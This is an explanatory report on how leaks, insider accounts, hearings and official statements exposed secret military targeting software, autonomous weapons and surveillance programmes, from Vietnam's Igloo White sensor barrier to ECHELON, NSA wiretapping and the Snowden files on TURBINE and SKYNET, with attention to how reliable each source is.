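# What leaked documents have revealed about secret military autonomy and surveillance programmes

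## What is kept secret and how it becomes public

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use software to intercept communications, search surveillance footage and propose targets, and some weapons can pick out a target and strike it with no further human decision. Governments keep much of this work secret. Outsiders have learned about it from files that employees copied without permission, people who worked on the systems and later talked about them, government announcements, records that courts and legislatures required to be released, and the wreckage of weapons.

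Together, these sources seldom give a full account, even where a government seems open. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the command in a speech at a Marine Corps base at the end of September 2026. Six months earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior Pentagon officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing any lethal autonomous weapon.

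How much such evidence reveals, and how soon, also matters for arms control. States that agreed to limit advanced AI would have to judge whether a partner was running a hidden project, and past military programmes show how well states have kept similar secrets.

### The kill chain and the software along it

Military planners break an attack into a sequence of steps, known informally as the kill chain. The Pentagon's manual for joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), sets out the usual American version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. An analyst finds a possible target in surveillance data or intelligence reports, then fixes it by establishing its exact location. Someone must then track it until the strike or until a commander drops it. In the "target" step, staff weigh the target's value, match it with an available weapon and obtain approval. Forces then carry out the strike, and staff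 assess what it did.

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives a timeline of an attempt to kill Saddam Hussein. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed him in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the site. Hussein survived, and American troops captured him that December. Speeding up the later steps, which officials praise software for doing, does not correct a mistaken or outdated initial report.

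Software now has a part in every step. EGIC's *A Remodelled War at Scale* describes computer vision that identifies possible targets, autonomous platforms that refine the coordinates, language models that generate and rank target lists, and automated tools that estimate collateral damage. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference text, also applies the same six steps to nonlethal means such as information operations. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines a "target" as any person or object against which forces might use a lethal or non-lethal capability, which is broader than the American definition. A leaked "target list" may therefore name people whom a military meant to influence rather than attack, and a reader has to establish which meaning the list's compilers intended.

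Three kinds of system are used in this chain. Surveillance systems collect and sort the data that analysts use to find, fix and track targets. Decision-support systems propose, rank or display targets for humans who make the formal decision. Autonomous weapons select and engage targets themselves. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override but does not have to direct. A missile that homes in on a target a human has chosen is only semi-autonomous.

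Real systems can be placed on this scale with some confidence. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for United Nations talks, lists Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area, among the autonomous weapons. It lists Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that draw inferences from data to classify people or objects, under "insight", one of the uses of AI that inform human decisions.

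Critics doubt that the distinction between decision support and autonomy means much in combat. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, called it "pretty superficial in practice" in the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Khlaaf cites automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Under time pressure, an officer who approves every proposal adds little to the decision. Automation bias is a general tendency, however, and only evidence from inside an operation can show whether the officers in a given unit checked the recommendations.

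Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so software that only proposes targets appears to fall outside that review. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of an autonomous weapon system, which currently depends on what a system does and not on its physical form. Most of the leaked material concerns surveillance and decision-support software, which the weapons rules cover least.

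### Five layers of secrecy

A government can hide five separate facts about a programme: that it exists, who builds it, that forces are using it, how it works and how well it performs.

Suppose a defence ministry announces Project Lantern, which will "help analysts make sense of drone video". The public now knows that Lantern exists. The ministry does not name the software firm, a subcontractor to an engineering company, or mention that a squadron has relied on Lantern over a war zone since the spring. It also keeps secret that Lantern flags a vehicle as suspicious when the phones inside it have recently been near the phones of known fighters, and that in a trial, one flagged vehicle in four turned out to be carrying civilians. A leaked invoice would expose only the firm, and a pilot could describe how Lantern is used without knowing about the trial.

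Partial secrecy of this kind is common. The Pentagon officially launched Project Maven, its programme for analysing drone footage with AI, but the public did not know about a contractor working on it. *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), found that the Pentagon's inventories of AI systems are secret, although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. Congress, let alone the public, often does not receive even basic information about the types of system, how well they work and whether they comply with the laws of war.

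How well these systems perform is the hardest thing to uncover, in part because the government may not know and so may have no test results to leak. Many of the systems belong to private vendors, and Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself has the data to monitor them. Human Rights Watch adds that operators often cannot tell how a system arrived at an output, sometimes because of classification or trade secrets and sometimes because the software leaves no readable record of its reasoning. The figures that do circulate should be treated with caution. In the same interview, Khlaaf put the baseline accuracy of military AI at 30 to 60 per cent, but did not tie the number to a particular system or test.

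### Classification and compartments

American officials classify information under President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Its three levels depend on the harm that an official could reasonably expect from an unauthorised release: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To read a classified file, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the contents. For exceptionally sensitive work, a few senior officials may create a special access program, which is restricted to a short list of people. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) described three grades of these programs at the Pentagon. Officials may admit that an "acknowledged" program exists, but the existence of an "unacknowledged" one is secret, as it once was for Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket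 meant for missile defence. A "waived" program is exempt from the normal reports to Congress, and only eight senior members of the defence committees may learn of it. Programs can also contain compartments, sub-compartments and projects.

These rules affect how far a leak can be trusted to represent a whole programme. The writer Dave Roos notes that some Top Secret documents are open to only hundreds or even dozens of people. Few people can leak such a document, and someone who does may have seen only one compartment of a larger programme. A genuine file can therefore give a false impression of the programme's overall purpose.

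Under Obama's order, a leak does not automatically declassify a file, so officials may refuse to discuss it even after newspapers have printed it. Their refusal is not evidence for or against the file's authenticity. The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but an outsider cannot tell from a classification stamp whether they obeyed. The stamp does not prove that the contents are important either. The Pentagon's own leadership has complained in a memo of "dysfunction" from outdated classification procedures (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

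### Channels of disclosure

A leak is a release of non-public documents or data by someone who lacks the authority to release them. A genuine leaked document is good evidence of what officials told one another at the time, and it can expose any of the five layers, including a method or an error rate that no spokesperson would volunteer. But officials write for a purpose, so a slide deck may be a pitch for funding, and a plan may describe something that was never built. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on guidance that came two months after Hegseth's proposal. The deadlines in such a memo show what its signatories wanted by a given date, but the command may not meet them. Leakers and editors also choose what to publish, and documents can be forged. It can also be unclear whether a document was leaked, since officials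 sometimes give documents to reporters with their superiors' approval.

Insiders who worked on a programme can describe what documents leave out, such as whether analysts really checked the machine's proposals or how a unit behaved when the software failed. They may or may not have papers to support their accounts. Maven's budget is classified, yet Manson reconstructed the project's history in depth for a recent book through hundreds of interviews, according to a review in Lawfare. Memory fades, however, and a former employee may have a grievance or a reputation to protect. When the source is anonymous, readers cannot judge any of this and must rely on the journalist. Several insiders who agree are more persuasive than one, provided that they saw the events separately and are not repeating the same rumour.

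Official disclosure covers whatever a government chooses to publish or state. It is strong evidence that a programme exists, because a ministry has little reason to invent one except to bluff a rival, but much weaker evidence of how the programme is conducted or how well it performs. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of the US military's Central Command, has said publicly that American forces use advanced AI tools and that these can turn hours or days of work into seconds. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, he added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His admission that forces use the tools is strong evidence, but his assurance about human control defends operations he commands, and it does not specify how long those humans spend on each decision.

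Courts, legislatures and freedom-of-information laws can force a government to release records it would rather keep secret. These records are authentic, and the Pentagon's freedom-of-information reading room holds the 2018 targeting manual itself. But the procedure favours people who already know what to ask for. Anyone who requests a declassification review under Obama's order must describe the document specifically enough for staff to find it, and a leak often makes that possible. An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when their existence is itself secret. Foreign governments cannot request this kind of review from American intelligence agencies. Redactions can also remove a paragraph that would change the meaning of the rest. Information disclosed to a legislature may not reach the public. For example, the defense secretary must report to the congressional defence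 committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Physical evidence does not depend on anyone being candid. A recovered drone proves that someone built it, and its cameras and processors indicate what it could do, but they rarely show what it did on its last flight or whether an operator was steering it. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the V2U can "reportedly" choose and attack targets by itself, a sensible caution because the description comes from Russia's opponent in the war. Human Rights Watch also uses "reportedly" when describing the Kargu-2, a drone that government-aligned forces used in Libya.

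Open-source evidence includes satellite images, budgets, job advertisements and contract notices. A contract proves that a government promised money, but not that it got a working system. In 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets with AI, but according to Toh and Ayoub the partnership produced no effective prototype. Researchers who piece this evidence together can infer connections that don't exist. They can also come close enough to the truth to worry officials, who may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals a connection that no single fact reveals.

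## Leaks before 2013: the sensor barrier in Vietnam and the interception networks

On 1 December 1967 the US Air Force began operating a network of hidden microphones and vibration detectors in Laos to find North Vietnamese trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route into South Vietnam. The network, known from 1968 as Igloo White, was an early decision-support system. Computers worked out where trucks were and where they would soon be, and officers decided whether to bomb them.

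### How Igloo White produced a target

*Igloo White, July 1968* (Caine, 1970), a secret history that the Air Force has since declassified, describes how jets dropped the sensors in strings of three to six along roads and near suspected truck parks. Acoustic sensors hung in the jungle canopy or stuck in the ground and picked up sound, while seismic sensors buried themselves and picked up vibration. A camera on the aircraft photographed the ground at the moment of release so that staff could compute each sensor's position to within about 40 to 60 metres.

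A sensor set off by a truck radioed its identity code to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed the signal to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at an air base in Thailand. Every five minutes an IBM computer there printed a sheet showing how often each sensor had fired in each of the previous 40 minutes. Analysts looked for neighbouring sensors that fired in sequence. If two sensors a kilometre apart fired four minutes apart, for example, the convoy was moving at about 15 kilometres an hour and would reach a point two kilometres further on in eight minutes.

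From November 1969 the centre used such predictions to direct strikes. A fighter pilot and an intelligence officer watched screens showing a map of the road, on which a "worm" moved at the convoy's computed speed. The screens also showed the convoy's expected arrival time at several predetermined strike points. If the two men doubted a signal, they compared it with other sensors or asked a colleague to listen to the audio. They then called in aircraft to strike a given point at a given minute. The aircraft generally dropped cluster bombs, which covered a strip about 3,000 feet long and 1,100 feet to either side of the target.

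An Air Force study found that the analysts' truck counts came close to those of airborne observers, though the analysts slightly overcounted trucks in large convoys. The effect of the bombing was much less certain. By mid-January 1970 nobody had observed the results of 64 per cent of the operation's fast-jet strikes. On one night crews reported four fires and one silenced gun from 23 attacks. Later photographs showed 19 destroyed trucks, but no one could confirm that those attacks had destroyed them. Caine's overall verdict that the system was "both effective and accurate" came from the service that ran it and rested mainly on how well it detected traffic.

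### How the barrier became public

General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff and former commander in Vietnam, spoke openly about the technology in October 1969. "No more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield," he said, in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*. He predicted that computers and automated fire control would let the Army locate, track and target an enemy almost instantly. He also said that the Pentagon had asked scientists for sensors to find enemy forces on infiltration routes, and that the Army had made plans in 1967 to use them throughout the battlefield. He confirmed that the sensors existed but did not mention the operation in Laos or the centre in Thailand.

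Senator Barry Goldwater, a supporter of the sensor programme, accidentally disclosed where American forces were using it, more than two and a half years after operations began. In July 1970 another senator, William Proxmire, attacked the programme for its cost and because its sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children. Proxmire had taken his information from trade and military magazines, but Goldwater assumed that secret information had become public and felt free to discuss it. According to a hostile article in the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper, Goldwater first revealed that the equipment was helping forces in Laos, then said that the "real guts" of the system were in Thailand and that it was used on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

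That November a Senate subcommittee questioned officers for three days in closed session, and in 1971 the government printed the record as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Investigation into electronic battlefield program*. The testimony revealed how the system worked and some of its weaknesses. According to the Emerald's account, General John Deane conceded that only overheard voices might identify people near a sensor as enemies. Otherwise commanders had to rely on knowing where their own troops were. Asked about false alarms, a major said they had caused trouble and that the military now called them "non targetable" activations.

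The hearings did not settle what the programme cost or achieved. Proxmire had put the cost at more than $2 billion, the Armed Services Committee's chairman at no more than $1.685 billion and the subcommittee at $3.25 billion. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, arrived at $1.4 billion for the fiscal years 1967 to 1970. Much of the gap arose because the estimates covered different things. GAO's *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, which it sent to Proxmire in 1971, counted the sensors and related munitions for Southeast Asia but not the Army's other battlefield computers and night-vision devices. GAO added that people had confused the sensor programme with the Army's plans for a future battlefield control system. For instance, the Emerald's warning that nobody would know why a computer had ordered a bombing concerned the future system,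 not Igloo White.

To keep its report unclassified, GAO left out the operating statistics, the bomb damage figures and even the location of the monitoring centres, although Goldwater had already named Thailand. It also concluded that an objective evaluation of the sensors' effectiveness was not feasible, so their performance remained the most closely protected information about the programme.

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of American decision-making on Vietnam. The Papers showed that the plan for the barrier, with its sensors, relay aircraft, mines and bombs, came from JASON, a group of about forty academic scientists who advised the Pentagon in private. The New York Times' *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study* (1971) reproduced documents from late 1966 to mid-1967, when the defense secretary, Robert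 McNamara, was losing faith in the war.

*Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) lists the leading physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Leon Lederman among its authors. In *An Insider's Account*, Deitchman recalled devising the basic scheme with five JASON members in a single afternoon. The government adopted the scheme quickly. The study is dated August 1966, and a memo from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1966) shows that McNamara asked for the Chiefs' views on 3 September and issued a directive to the general in charge on 15 September, two days before they replied.

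Deitchman noted that the Papers gave the study's conclusions only briefly and omitted most of the investigation of supply routes on which they were based. Even so, the leak turned a dispute about equipment into one about the responsibility of named professions and institutions. In December 1972 *Science Against the People*, a booklet by Berkeley scientists and engineers (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), condemned JASON for its part in "automated warfare". By then officials had disclosed most of what the public knew about the barrier, and the leak had revealed how it originated.

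### Telegrams and telephone calls

North Vietnamese soldiers could find sensors in the jungle, and the Air Force suspected them of tampering with some. People usually find no sign that an agency has intercepted their messages, and interception programmes stayed hidden for longer than the sensor barrier.

In July 1972 the magazine *Ramparts* published an interview with "Winslow Peck", a former analyst for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. According to the New Zealand Press Association, he claimed that the United States tracked every Soviet aircraft and missile submarine and routinely decoded Soviet communications. American intelligence could also monitor every transatlantic telephone call, according to the article. The White House, the Pentagon and the NSA declined to comment, The Press reported in *No comment* (1972).

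Reporters soon identified Peck as Perry Fellwock. Peterson's *A Lack of Intelligence* described him as a 26-year-old who had left active duty in 1969. *Ramparts* had introduced him as "a senior NSA analyst", as quoted in The Real News Network's *After 30 Years of Silence, the Original NSA Whistleblower Looks Back*, but he had been an Air Force sergeant. He knew the listening post in Istanbul where he had worked, but was less well placed to vouch for worldwide capabilities. His account appeared 20 years after the NSA was created in 1952, and because officials stayed silent, readers could not tell which parts were sound.

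When Senator Frank Church opened a hearing on the NSA in October 1975, he said that most Americans did not know the agency's name, according to the hearing record, *Intelligence Activities*. Church chaired a Senate investigation of the intelligence services. Its most striking discovery about the NSA was SHAMROCK, an arrangement under which three companies handed over international telegrams. It ran from August 1945 to May 1975, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. The NSA estimated that analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the last two years of the arrangement.

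According to the committee's public statement of 6 November 1975, RCA Global and ITT World Communications gave the NSA the great bulk of their international traffic, and the agency picked out messages of interest. Western Union International sorted its own traffic and passed on the messages of certain foreign targets, along with everything sent to one country. The Church Committee (1975) found that the companies had understood at the outset that the NSA would take only the traffic of foreign intelligence targets. The companies had also decided to keep no documents, and the government's surviving papers covered only discussions in 1947 and 1949, so even with a legislature's powers, investigators had to rely on witnesses for much of the history.

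Attorney General Edward Levi went in person to a House subcommittee to urge it to postpone or cancel its hearing, but could not say which security interests were at risk. Two of the companies refused to testify without a subpoena. The public learned of SHAMROCK 30 years after it began, and only after the defense secretary had ended it that May.

### ECHELON

Journalists and researchers uncovered the next network through fieldwork and insiders. In the early 1970s they mapped the microwave towers that ostensibly carried Britain's long-distance calls and found a separate set of links to Menwith Hill, an American base in Yorkshire. Wright, who was involved, recalls that the authorities responded with arrests, a police raid on his university and a trial of other researchers, including the journalist Duncan Campbell.

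Campbell published the first report on ECHELON, a system for intercepting international communications, in the *New Statesman* on 12 August 1988. The article named Margaret Newsham, a computer systems manager who had worked for an NSA contractor, but Campbell did not identify her as his main source until 2000, with her permission (Campbell, 2000). If the links that Wright describes belonged to the same network, it had existed for at least 15 years before the article exposed it.

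Newsham had also told congressional officials that the system intercepted Senator Strom Thurmond's communications, a serious charge because Thurmond was an American politician. Thurmond spoke to the NSA and then told a newspaper that he did not believe the charge. Campbell's 1988 article suggested that he might not want to "rock the boat". That may be right, but it is not evidence of the interception, and the charge still rested on Newsham's word.

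The story attracted little attention until the late 1990s, when further reports prompted the European Parliament to set up a temporary committee to investigate. Schmid, who led the committee's work, published its findings in *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception* (2001). The committee had no formal proof, but it considered the system's existence "no longer in doubt" because many statements, including some from American sources, agreed with one another (European Parliament, *Echelon interception system*, 2001). It named the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as participants. Parliament adopted the resolution by 367 votes to 154, and the European Commission (2001) accepted that the report's many references built up "a body of evidence".

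ECHELON's critics were right that the five countries ran a shared system and that it reached private and commercial messages. Their claims about its power and purpose had less support. Popular accounts said it listened to every telephone call, fax and email in Europe, but Schmid called it "hopelessly overestimated", as Telepolis' *Echelon hopelessly overestimated* reported. Critics also said that Washington used it to win contracts for American companies, but Agence Europe (2001) reported that the committee found no concrete proof of this. One exaggeration went back to *Ramparts*. In a message that Young (1998) reposted in *More on Global SIGINT*, Campbell complained that later reporters had confused what Fellwock wrote about picking out telephone calls by keyword.

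### Wiretapping after September 2001

On 16 December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that President George W. Bush had secretly authorised the NSA to monitor the calls and emails of people inside the United States without warrants. The programme had begun about four years earlier. *Bush Lets U.S. Spy on Callers Without Courts* (Risen and Lichtblau, 2005) drew on about a dozen current and former officials, some of whom doubted that the programme was legal. The article reported that up to 500 people in the country were under surveillance at any given time.

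The White House asked the *Times* not to publish the story, arguing that it could endanger investigations and alert terrorists. According to Newswatch's *At the Times, a Scoop Deferred* (2005), the newspaper delayed the story for a year and removed some details, and reporters who wanted to publish earlier clashed with their editors. One of the story's two reporters had a book coming out that contained it.

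Bush confirmed the programme in a radio address the next day, which made this leak unusually easy to verify, though he did not confirm every detail. In a Top Secret memo written three days after publication, the NSA (2005) judged that the article combined "accurate and inaccurate information". The memo became public only in 2015, so readers at the time could not have known that the agency disputed parts of the story.

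On 20 January 2006, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, brought company documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, according to later testimony by its lawyer Bankston. Klein described cables that split the light signals in AT&T's San Francisco office and sent a copy of the traffic to a locked room, 641A. The documents listed a monitoring device made by the company Narus. Government Executive's *Telecom giant pulled into domestic eavesdropping controversy* (2006) found his account technically plausible and consistent with what people familiar with the NSA's domestic work were saying.

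EFF used the material in a lawsuit against AT&T, and the government asked the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. The public could read only a redacted version of Klein's declaration. On 22 May, *Wired* published his statement and excerpts from the documents. According to a filing in *Hepting et al v. AT&T Corp. et al*, the article appeared to reveal passages that were still blacked out in the public version. Klein dated the room to 2003, about three years before he came forward.

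The documents were strong evidence that AT&T had copied traffic into the room, but they could not establish what the NSA did with it. EFF's expert witness, a former adviser to the telecommunications regulator, supported the inference of surveillance, and EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility* noted that the equipment was suited to capturing and analysing large volumes of data. In a statement reproduced in CorpWatch's *AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, Klein went further and linked the room to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project that Congress had largely stopped funding in 2003. As a technician, he could know where the cables led, but the link to that project was his own interpretation. Outsiders had little documentary evidence of what happened to intercepted data inside the NSA until Edward Snowden's leak in 2013.

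## The Snowden files: automated surveillance and the SKYNET experiment

Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, copied a large archive of classified files and passed them to journalists, who began publishing from it in June 2013. Fellwock and Klein had each known about a single site, a listening post and a locked room respectively. Snowden's archive held budgets, court orders, training slides and messages analysts had posted for one another, so outsiders could compare what the agency told the public with what it told its own staff.

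### Phone records, PRISM and a denial to the Senate

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a secret order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national-security surveillance inside the United States. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA, every day, the metadata of its customers' calls: the numbers at each end, the time and the duration, but not the conversation. USA Today had reported in 2006, from unnamed sources, that the agency was building a database of Americans' calls. Two of the companies named in the report denied taking part, and the newspaper conceded that it could not confirm their role. After the Guardian published the order, Dianne Feinstein, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, acknowledged that it was a routine renewal of a seven-year-old arrangement.

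Less than three months earlier, on 12 March, Senator Ron Wyden had asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied in open session, then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden sat on the Intelligence Committee and knew that the NSA was collecting phone records, but could not lawfully say so. After the leak, Clapper first described his reply as the "least untruthful" one he could give in public. In a letter to Feinstein later that June, he called it "clearly erroneous" and said he had been thinking of a different programme. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that he understood the question and the second that he did not.

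The day after the phone order appeared, the Guardian and the Washington Post revealed PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails, photographs and other content from internet companies. The Post reported that the NSA and the FBI were "tapping directly into the central servers" of nine firms (reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes, 2014). Google, Facebook, Apple and Yahoo denied giving the NSA direct access, although one leaked slide referred to collection directly from the companies' servers. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified material, described a different procedure. The government sent a company a selector, such as an email address, with a legal demand, and the company handed over that account's communications. The companies' denial was therefore probably accurate about the method, even though the slide and the programme were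 genuine. The slide was for analysts, who had little reason to care whether the NSA or the company extracted the data.

Clapper confirmed both programmes within days, and over the following months the government declassified court orders and opinions, some in response to a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the EFF. These records revealed that NSA computers compared incoming phone records every day with an "alert list" of numbers. In 2009 the government had admitted to the surveillance court that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the required standard of suspicion. The oversight board reported in January 2014 that it knew of no case in which the phone-records programme had directly helped to discover a previously unknown terrorist plot. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

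### Automated listening, face matching and hacking

The alert list was simple automation, but other files described more ambitious software, including some that searched speech. Telephone calls had always been slow to exploit because someone had to listen to them. In May 2015 Dan Froomkin reported in The Intercept, a news site launched to publish from the archive, that the NSA had software to turn speech into rough transcripts, which staff likened to a "Google for Voice". The files suggest that the agency began using such tools widely only in the mid-2000s, although popular accounts had credited ECHELON with this ability in the 1990s. The transcripts contained many errors, but analysts could still search them for keywords and decide which recordings to play. The files did not reveal how many calls the NSA processed in this way, or how many of them were Americans'.

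The agency also collected images of faces. The New York Times reported in June 2014 that, according to documents from 2011, the agency collected millions of images a day, of which about 55,000 were good enough for facial recognition. Some of the documents showed mistakes. When staff searched with a photograph of Osama bin Laden, the results included four other bearded men who looked only slightly like him. Staff shared such errors in internal briefings, but no spokesperson had mentioned them.

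The best-documented case of automation is TURBINE, which managed "implants", malware that the NSA hid in foreign computers and routers to copy data or take control. The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Japan Times (2013), described a leaked budget that listed a $652 million project, GENIE, for planting them. The Post also counted 231 offensive American cyber-operations in 2011 and found that the agency had more implants than its staff could handle. That year, staff made full use of only 8,448 of the 68,975 machines with active implants.

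The NSA developed TURBINE to address this shortage of people. The agency ran only 100 to 150 implants in 2004, according to The Intercept (2014), and in a 2009 presentation its staff complained that human "drivers" limited large-scale work. They designed TURBINE to control implants in groups instead of one at a time. A user could ask for everything about a given application without knowing where the infected computer stored the files. A component called the Expert System chose which tools an implant needed to extract the data.

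TURBINE could also infect machines. A network of sensors, TURMOIL, monitored internet traffic for selectors, such as an email address or a cookie that identified a browser. When a target visited a site that the NSA could exploit, the sensors alerted TURBINE, which sent its own data to the target's computer within a fraction of a second. In one version, QUANTUMHAND, the data imitated a reply from Facebook, and the target's computer accepted it along with the malware it carried. The NSA tested QUANTUMHAND on about a dozen targets before putting it into operation in October 2010. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the technique was aimed at specific people, but asked how anyone could know that the automated system hit only those people. At this speed, nobody could review each infection as it happened. People chose the selectors, and the published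 files give no error rate for the system that acted on them.

On 13 March 2014, the day after the article appeared, the NSA issued its *Statement in Response to Press Allegations* (2014), which rejected as inaccurate the reports that it had infected millions of computers and was impersonating American websites. The Intercept (2014) replied that it had never reported millions of infections, only that the NSA built TURBINE to handle millions of implants and that the actual number was between 85,000 and 100,000. That is a fair defence of the text, but the headline, which said the NSA planned to infect "millions" of computers, invited the misreading. On impersonation, an NSA document of April 2011 described the agency pretending to be "the Facebook server". The denial was in the present tense and referred to "websites". Facebook had meanwhile moved its users to encrypted connections, which would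 make such impersonation much harder, so the denial may have been literally true by 2014 and still misleading about the past.

TURBINE had been working since at least July 2010, about three years before the Post first mentioned it. Several documents from different dates, including a budget request, describe it and are good evidence that it was in use.

MonsterMind has no such support. In an interview with *Wired* in August 2014, Snowden described it as a cyber-defence program, then in development, that would block attacks and automatically strike back. According to the passage Schneier quotes in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*, the software would scan traffic for signs of a foreign attack and stop the attack at the border, as programs had done for decades. Snowden warned that an attacker could disguise where an attack came from, so the software might retaliate against an innocent country.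 The Moscow Times (2014) reported his fear that a misfire could start a war between Russia and the United States.

Any automatic retaliation carries the danger he described, whether or not MonsterMind existed. The public has only his word that it did, because no journalist has published a document about it. His explanations for leaking also seem inconsistent. The Moscow Times reported that MonsterMind was the final straw, but in January 2014 he had told German television that the breaking point was Clapper's testimony. He may have meant that both mattered.

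### How SKYNET scored a telephone

With SKYNET, the NSA tried to find new suspects by the way they used their phones, whereas TURBINE acted on people analysts had already chosen. The main source is the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a deck of 20 slides dated 5 June 2012 and published by The Intercept. The analysts were looking for couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. A year earlier, the United States had found bin Laden in Pakistan by tracking one such courier, partly through the pattern of his calls.

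The analysts began with about 55 million selectors (phone numbers and SIM codes) that had appeared in Pakistan and not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. A second deck published on the same day, also titled *SKYNET* (2015), attributes the call records to "major" Pakistani telephone companies but does not explain how the NSA got them. Analysts usually start from a suspect and look at who that person calls, but in this experiment they deliberately ignored such links and searched for strangers whose habits resembled a courier's.

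To compare habits, the analysts reduced each selector's records to 80 measurements, or "features", of routine, travel and contacts. One was the number of different mobile-phone masts the phone had connected to, a rough measure of travel on which couriers scored higher than typical Pakistani users. Another was the average number of incoming calls a day. The slides concern telephone metadata, but Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) also lists social media activity among the features. This error probably comes from the analysts' phrase "social network", which here would mean who calls whom.

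The analysts worked from seven known couriers, each represented by a phone number paired with a SIM code. Their first method averaged the couriers' features into a "centroid", the profile of a typical courier, and scored every other selector by how close it was to that profile. This worked badly because averaging obscures combinations of features. If some couriers travel a great deal and others rarely switch their phones on, the average matches neither group.

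They then tried a random forest, a standard machine-learning technique made up of decision trees. Each tree sorts selectors through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether a phone used more than 40 masts in a month and the next, for phones that did, whether it made fewer than two calls a day. The sorting continues until most of the selectors left in a branch are of one kind. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its examples too closely, so the software builds many trees, each from a random sample of the examples and with questions chosen from random subsets of the features. A selector's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier.

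The analysts had too few couriers to set aside a separate test group, so they removed one, trained the forest on the other six and a sample of ordinary Pakistani selectors, and checked how highly it scored the one they had removed. They repeated this for each of the seven. For comparison, they used 100,000 randomly drawn selectors, assuming that none belonged to a target.

Any such score needs a cut-off. A lower one catches more couriers but also raises the false alarm rate, which is the share of non-targets wrongly flagged. The analysts compared their methods at a cut-off that missed half of the known couriers. The first three columns below give their results, and the last applies each false alarm rate to 55 million selectors.

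| Method | Courier examples used in training | False alarm rate when missing half the couriers | Selectors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 50% | 27.5 million |
| Centroid, outgoing-call features | Known couriers | 43% | 23.7 million |
| Centroid, all features | Known couriers | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest, outgoing-call features | Known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
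| Random forest, outgoing-call features | Known couriers and selectors from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

To get the extra examples in the last row, the analysts searched a database of NSA reports for the word "courier". They extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. This gave them more data but made the method somewhat circular, because they had chosen the new examples partly for the behaviour that the forest was supposed to discover.

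### What the error rates meant

Nextgov and other outlets reported that SKYNET could have mislabelled 99,000 people. The arithmetic is right (0.0018 × 55 million), but the NSA counted selectors, not people. A person may own several SIM cards, and a family may share one. The lower rate, 0.008 per cent, gives about 4,400, but it is based on only eight mislabelled selectors in a test of 100,000.

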